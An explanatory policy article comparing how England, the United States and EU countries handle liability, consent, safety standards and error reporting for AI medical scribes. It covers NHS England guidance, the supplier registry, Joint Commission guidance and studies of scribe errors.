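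In 1994 the American law professors Kenneth Abraham and Paul Weiler argued for *enterprise liability*, under which hospitals would replace individual doctors as the defendants in malpractice claims. Applied to AI scribes, this would make the hospital liable for every negligent error in a note, whether or not it employed the doctor. The hospital would then have a financial reason to test the tool, fix the template and give doctors time to review notes. Doctors have objected that a hospital that pays for every mistake will want more control over how they work. The proposal also does little for a GP who owns the practice, because the GP is the enterprise. And a hospital can't repair a vendor's model, so it would still need a way to recover some of the money from the vendor.

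In 2014, the law professor David Vladeck suggested a broader version for self-driving cars, in which courts would treat the companies that contributed to a vehicle as a *common enterprise* and the injured person wouldn't have to prove which was at fault. For an AI scribe, the enterprise could include the vendor, the model developer and the speech recognition company. This would spare the patient an expensive argument about whether the transcript or the language model omitted the allergy. But it could also make a model developer pay for a badly designed template it had never seen. Small vendors might struggle to get insurance, and large ones would probably use their contracts to pass the cost back to hospitals.

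Medical Protection has called for shared liability, and the American Medical Association has proposed protection for doctors. Both proposals would keep clinicians involved but limit their liability. A law along these lines could protect a doctor who had reviewed the draft properly, but it would have to define a proper review, and any simple test would invite evasion. If the law required the note to stay open for 60 seconds, some doctors would leave it open without reading it. Patients could also go without compensation if the law protected doctors before it was clear that anyone else would have to pay.

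New Zealand avoids most of these arguments by compensating patients for treatment injuries regardless of who was at fault. A similar fund for AI documentation errors could pay the penicillin patient quickly, even if both doctors had been careful. The usual objection is that when a common fund pays for injuries, nobody has a financial reason to prevent them. The fund could charge hospitals and vendors with worse safety records more, but it would need error reports to do so, and device law doesn't require anyone to file them for an ordinary AI scribe.

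## How have hospitals, health services and professional bodies handled it so far?

NHS England has published detailed national guidance on AI scribes, but it leaves nearly every decision about them to local trusts and GP practices. American health systems write their own policies, and the best-known US national guidance is voluntary. EU countries run their own health services, so their hospitals have no common rulebook for buying or auditing scribes. Most of these institutions say far more about their procedures than about how many incorrect notes go undetected.

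### England: a warning, then a guide

On 9 June 2025, Alec Price-Forbes, NHS England's national chief clinical information officer, sent NHS organisations a letter warning them about AI scribes that did not meet NHS England's standards. According to HSJ's *NHSE orders trusts to halt ‘safety risk’ AI projects* (2025), he ordered them to "pause, reject or stop engagement" with their suppliers. The letter placed liability for non-compliant tools on "the local NHS trust, primary care practice or individual clinicians".

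NHS England's letter can't settle who is liable, because the courts decide that. But because of the letter, a GP who kept using an unapproved app after June 2025 would struggle to claim that nobody had warned the profession.

NHS England has since revised its adoption guidance, most recently to match the MHRA's July 2026 position on medical devices. Under version 3, NHS England expects an organisation that wants a scribe to:

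1. appoint a clinical safety officer and identify the main risks;
2. complete a DPIA and a clinical safety assessment;
3. connect the scribe to its electronic record, so that staff don't paste notes into the wrong chart;
4. train users and have them approve every output before anyone acts on it;
5. audit notes and review incident reports once the scribe is in use.

Pilots have to meet the same standards and may last no more than four months.

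The audits are the most promising part. NHS England wants organisations to collect and analyse their own monitoring data, independently of the vendor's. They should also check how well the scribe works with different accents and whether any patients are avoiding the service because of the scribe. But the guidance doesn't specify how many notes to audit or what error rate should end a pilot, so a trust that reads 20 notes a year and one that reads 2,000 could both say they had followed it.

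The adoption guidance isn't meant for individuals who use a tool without their organisation's supervision. This leaves a large gap in general practice, where only about a quarter of the GP users in Derksen and colleagues' survey had a scribe that their practice had commissioned. Separate NHS England advice partly fills this gap by telling professionals to check that their organisation has approved a product before they use it. Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026) reports that the data protection regulator and the National Data Guardian, who advises on the use of patient information, contributed to NHS England's April 2026 information governance guidance.

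After launch, the main outside check is the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects health providers in England. Its inspectors may look at whether staff have had training, whether the organisation introduced the tool safely and whether it has a process for reporting incidents.

### The safety officer and the two standards

The clinical safety assessment comes from two NHS standards. DCB0129 applies to the company that makes a health IT product, and DCB0160 applies to the organisation that uses it. Both require the company or organisation to name a *clinical safety officer* (a clinician trained in digital safety) and to make a written case that it has identified and reduced the risks.

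For the scribe in the penicillin case, the vendor's hazard log might list a false statement that a patient has no allergies, along with how severe the harm could be and which design features make it less likely. The hospital would then assess its own circumstances, such as a note template with an allergy heading and ten-minute appointments. Each hospital needs its own safety case, although the vendor can reuse the same one for every customer.

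The clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160 have less legal force than people often assume. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that organisations must "have regard to" the current versions, which date from 2018. *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless describes both as legal requirements. The wording of the underlying statute changed to "must comply" in July 2025, and since February 2026 the statute can 'bind' IT suppliers too, but NHS England expects these powers to take effect through future versions of the standards. It also accepts that the current versions don't adequately address the risks of newer technologies, such as ambient voice tools.

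Many organisations don't follow the standards. Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in early 2025, and 147 gave figures usable for calculating compliance. The median organisation had both safety cases for 25.6% of its digital tools. Of all the tools with data, 70.1% had neither.

These figures cover every kind of digital tool, not just scribes, and they predate most of the guidance above. The trusts also seem to have counted differently, since one reported three tools and another 1,115. A product with missing documents isn't necessarily dangerous, but no central body monitors compliance, so patients can't easily find out whether anyone has assessed the scribe their doctor uses. In NHS England's focus groups, participants wanted the standards to stay mandatory and thought current enforcement was insufficient.

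### What the registry tells a buyer

NHS England's *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care* (2026) announced a national registry of 19 scribe suppliers on 16 January and urged NHS organisations to use it. By 8 October, NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* listed 30 suppliers. It states that "all assurance and decision-making" remains with the local organisation.

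Suppliers certify themselves for NHS England's *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry*. NHS England asks them for a completed assessment of clinical safety, data protection and security; evidence of benefit in the NHS; a video of the product working; a description of how they monitor performance; and prices. The evidence of benefit can be a case study, so a supplier could meet that requirement by showing that doctors finished their notes sooner.

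This saves each trust from collecting the same certificates again, but it doesn't show which scribe makes the fewest mistakes. The official notice is also confusing about medical devices. NHS England published the current version on 29 July 2026, the day the MHRA confirmed that plain scribes aren't devices, yet the notice still requires suppliers to hold Class I status. Under version 3 of the adoption guidance, suppliers need to register only where registration applies.

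GPs have tried to fill some of the gaps themselves. *Due Diligence for Automated Tools* (2026), from Essex LMC, a committee that represents local GPs, warns practices that a DPIA alone won't show compliance with NHS requirements. It includes a letter practices can send to suppliers, with questions about how long the company keeps recordings, whether it trains AI on them, and whether its NHS approval covers summaries and coding as well as transcription. The questions are good, but none covers how often the notes are wrong. The committee also reports that delays in NHS approval have left practices with uneven access to compliant products, depending on which record system they use. Some GPs may therefore have been choosing between an unapproved scribe and no scribe at all.

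### When someone in England finds an error

If the doctor in Leeds discovers the false allergy line before anyone prescribes penicillin, the doctor should correct the record and then report the error through the trust's incident system, which feeds a national database called Learn from Patient Safety Events. The safety officer can then update the hazard log and tell the vendor. If the product is a medical device, NHS England also asks the trust to report the error through the Yellow Card scheme, which the MHRA uses to collect reports of problems with medicines and devices.

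Staff have rarely used that scheme to report problems with scribes. HSJ found that the MHRA received five Yellow Card reports about them in the 12 months to May 2026, including reports of incorrect information and failures to save files. When HSJ looked up the 23 suppliers then on the registry, the reporting website listed only three, and the MHRA added the other 20 after HSJ asked. At UC Davis, 31 doctors found 19 potentially dangerous drafts in two months, so five reports from all of Britain in a year can't be a realistic count of such problems.

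Patients have supplied some of the missing information. In August 2026, *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Healthwatch England, the national body that represents patients, had found AI scribes making errors in the drug names and diagnoses they entered in NHS records.

The same month, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) opened an investigation into scribes in hospitals. HSSIB examines risks to patients across the English health system, and by law it doesn't determine blame or liability. According to its *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals*, hospitals are adopting the tools faster than anyone is establishing their safety, and AI incident reporting isn't yet mature enough to give confidence that staff are spotting new risks. Investigators will examine how scribes have harmed or might harm patients,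 what the safety risks are, and how people locally and nationally understand who is accountable.

HSSIB has no findings yet and expects to report in summer 2027. The investigation focuses on acute hospital care for adults, so its report may include little about general practice, where many of the tools are used. *AVT* (2026), by the law firm Mills & Reeve, expects the investigation to concentrate on scribes that aren't medical devices, because HSSIB refers to "generic AI systems". That looks like a misreading, because HSSIB uses the phrase for its method of analysis, which it developed for AI systems in general, and doesn't exclude medical devices.

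The rollout continues, and in its July letter with the MHRA, NHS England promised national support for adoption, starting with outpatient clinics, and a centre of excellence run with trusts that have already used scribes successfully. Most published results concern time. Healthcare Today's *Emergency clinicians in Leeds benefit from AI note-taking tool* (2026) reports that a pilot in a working emergency department in the city helped to free up clinicians. NHS England estimates a saving of up to two or three minutes per consultation. *Ambient Voice Technology (AVT)*, from the NHS-backed body Health Innovation West Midlands, describes the effect on cost and safety as still not well understood.

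### American health systems write their own rules

Consent procedures may differ from one American hospital to another. After the lawsuit against Sharp HealthCare, Sisson asked other San Diego providers what they did (*Does AI belong in the exam room?*). The table combines some of their answers with what hospitals elsewhere have published.

| Health system | Patient's agreement | Other arrangements |
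|---|---|---|
| UC San Diego Health | Written consent once a year, and spoken consent from everyone in the room at each visit | Security review before installation |
| Kaiser Permanente | Staff ask the patient and any companions | Clinicians use the tool for initial notes |
| Rady Children's, San Diego | Clinicians must obtain consent first | Limited pilot |
| Cleveland Clinic | Spoken consent | Live training; clinicians choose whether to use it and must approve each note |
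| MetroHealth, Cleveland | Patients can raise questions before the visit | 30 days' storage, then deletion |
| Penn Medicine | Consent; the patient can stop the recording at any time | A clinician reviews every note |
| Mayo Clinic, recordings by nurses | Recording unless the patient opts out | Includes emergency rooms |

UC San Diego's procedure, which combines an annual form with a spoken question at each visit, is the most thorough of these. The form gives the hospital a signed record if a patient later denies having agreed, and the question covers companions and patients who have changed their minds. Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, told Sisson that consent should be separate from the general paperwork and that patients should be able to withdraw it. The spoken question gives them a chance to do so, as long as the doctor asks it properly. The vendor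 Abridge's sample wording for customers mentions "a tool that records our conversation" but not the company that receives the recording.

404 Media's *Mayo Clinic is Using AI to Listen to Emergency Room Visits* reports that at least some patients probably don't know they are being recorded. Mayo's opt-out is of little use to them, and emergency patients have more urgent concerns than reading a notice. The procedure would also be legally riskier in Florida, where Mayo has a hospital and the law generally requires everyone's consent to recording. Penn Medicine's *Ambient documentation FAQs* describes a safer arrangement, with optional participation, in another state that requires everyone's consent.

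Some providers disclose very little. Scripps Health, one of San Diego's four largest providers, declined to tell Sisson whether it used an AI scribe. The privacy policy on Sharp's website was dated April 2003, about two decades before the software Sharp was accused of using secretly.

Cleveland Clinic has published the most about training. In spring 2025 it ran live online sessions for groups of 50, three times a day, and within 15 weeks more than 4,000 of its 6,000 eligible clinicians were actively using the scribe. At that pace it could have trained all 6,000 in 40 working days, so training a large workforce is feasible. These figures measure how quickly clinicians took up the tool, but not whether the sessions made them better at spotting errors such as a false allergy line. The clinic could have tested this by planting a few errors in practice drafts.

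MetroHealth, also in Cleveland, tells patients that it stores their information for 30 days on an encrypted server and that only their clinician can access it. Restricting access this way is good for privacy, but taken literally, it would prevent an independent reviewer from comparing the note with the recording. Only the clinician who had already signed the note could audit it. Patients with concerns about privacy or documentation can ask their care team to put them in touch with the right department.

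The best American evidence on errors comes from hospitals that studied their AI scribes, such as UC Davis Health and the University of Wisconsin. In their ordinary policies, hospitals mostly just promise that a clinician will check the draft.

### The Joint Commission's guidance binds nobody

On 17 September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, issued guidance on the responsible use of AI with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group that includes clinicians and technology companies. The two organizations describe it as an initial, high-level document. Becker's Hospital Review's *Joint Commission issues AI guidance for healthcare organizations* lists seven elements, including a governance structure, continuing quality monitoring and voluntary reporting of safety problems. The guidance covers all AI in health care, so a hospital would have to decide for itself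 how to monitor the quality of an AI scribe.

The law firm Fenwick's *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* confirms that the guidance is non-binding, so a hospital doesn't lose its accreditation for ignoring it. But according to the National Law Review, the guidance is likely to shape future accreditation requirements, which hospitals take very seriously because accreditation is a common route to Medicare payments. An injured patient's lawyer could also cite it as evidence of what a reasonable hospital does, even though the hospital never agreed to follow it.

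In 2026 the Joint Commission began certifying hospitals that can show they have governance, safeguards and monitoring for AI. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* reports that CHAI published detailed governance manuals a week earlier. According to the trade magazine 24x7, certification is voluntary and open to hospitals and health systems. Small independent practices, which have the least capacity to test an AI scribe, therefore don't seem to qualify.

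The certificate goes further than NHS England's registry in one respect: an outside body assesses the hospital using the AI, whereas the registry lists suppliers that have assessed themselves. But the certificate recognises good management, and a well-managed hospital can still have an AI scribe that records examinations that never took place. Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026) point out in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* that it is still unclear in the United States who should set the rules, validate the models and pay when something goes wrong. Voluntary guidance can help with the first two questions, but it can't settle who pays.

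### Three cases from the EU

France's national health authority, the Haute Autorité de santé, published a short guide to generative AI for health and care workers in October 2025. It advises them to learn how the tool works, verify what it produces, keep assessing whether it suits the job, and communicate with patients and colleagues about it. The hospital or practice still chooses the product. Like its English counterpart, the guide relies heavily on individual users to catch mistakes.

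The Dutch data protection authority issued a warning about chatbots in August 2024, after receiving breach reports from organisations whose staff had entered personal data into them. One report involved the GP practice employee mentioned earlier. The authority told organisations to agree clear rules with their staff about whether they may use chatbots and for which data. The GDPR's reporting duty worked well here, because a few organisations' mistakes led to a public warning for everyone else. A false line in a note doesn't trigger that duty, so a Dutch hospital whose scribe kept adding false allergy statements could correct each one without any regulator learning of the pattern.

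Researchers at Leiden University Medical Center published a test of Autoscriber, a Dutch scribe, in 2024. Medical students summarised recorded consultations themselves and also edited drafts that the software had written. The unedited drafts scored lower for quality than the students' own summaries. Editing brought the scores much closer but saved little time compared with writing a summary. The students worked from recordings and weren't practising doctors, so the time saved in a real clinic could be quite different. Still, the test measured how much human editing improves a draft, and few hospitals have published such results.

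| | England | United States | EU cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides to use the tool | Trust or practice | Health system or practice | Hospital or practice |
| Who checks after launch | The organisation and its safety officer; the CQC may inspect | The organisation; the Joint Commission, if the hospital seeks certification | The organisation; data protection authorities for the use of data |
| What follows an error | Correction and an incident report; a Yellow Card for devices | Correction; outside reporting is mostly voluntary for ordinary scribes | Correction under the GDPR; a report to the regulator if data leaked |
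| Published results | Mostly time saved; HSSIB due in 2027 | Error counts from a few academic centres | Leiden's test; the Dutch warning drew on breach reports |

### Which practices have evidence behind them?

Auditing notes against recordings has the best support, because doctors probably report only a fraction of the errors that a systematic check finds. An audit can be small. If an error occurs in one note out of a hundred, checking 300 randomly chosen notes gives about a 95% chance of finding it, provided the reviewers recognise it. The hospital has to keep some recordings long enough to check.

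Connecting the scribe to the record system is sensible because it spares doctors from copying and pasting notes, which they could paste into the wrong chart. Nobody seems to have measured how many mix-ups this prevents, and it doesn't stop false statements from entering the correct patient's chart.

Consent procedures serve their purpose, since few patients seem to refuse and a record like UC San Diego's would be valuable in a Californian court. They don't make the note more accurate, although patients who know that software drafted it may read it more closely.

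So far, safety cases, DPIAs and registry entries mainly record compliance. A good hazard log could have prevented the penicillin error if it had led someone to remove the stock phrase from the template. But a hospital can fill in the log by copying the vendor's text, and no study appears to have compared error rates in hospitals with and without these documents. Oskrochi and colleagues' figures would make such a comparison possible, because some NHS organisations have assessed all their tools and others none.

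The most common safeguard is to require a clinician to approve every note, but this rule is among the least tested. Hospitals could test it with little extra work by recording how many errors their auditors find in notes that doctors have already signed. NHS England already expects trusts to audit their notes, so it could ask them to publish these error counts.
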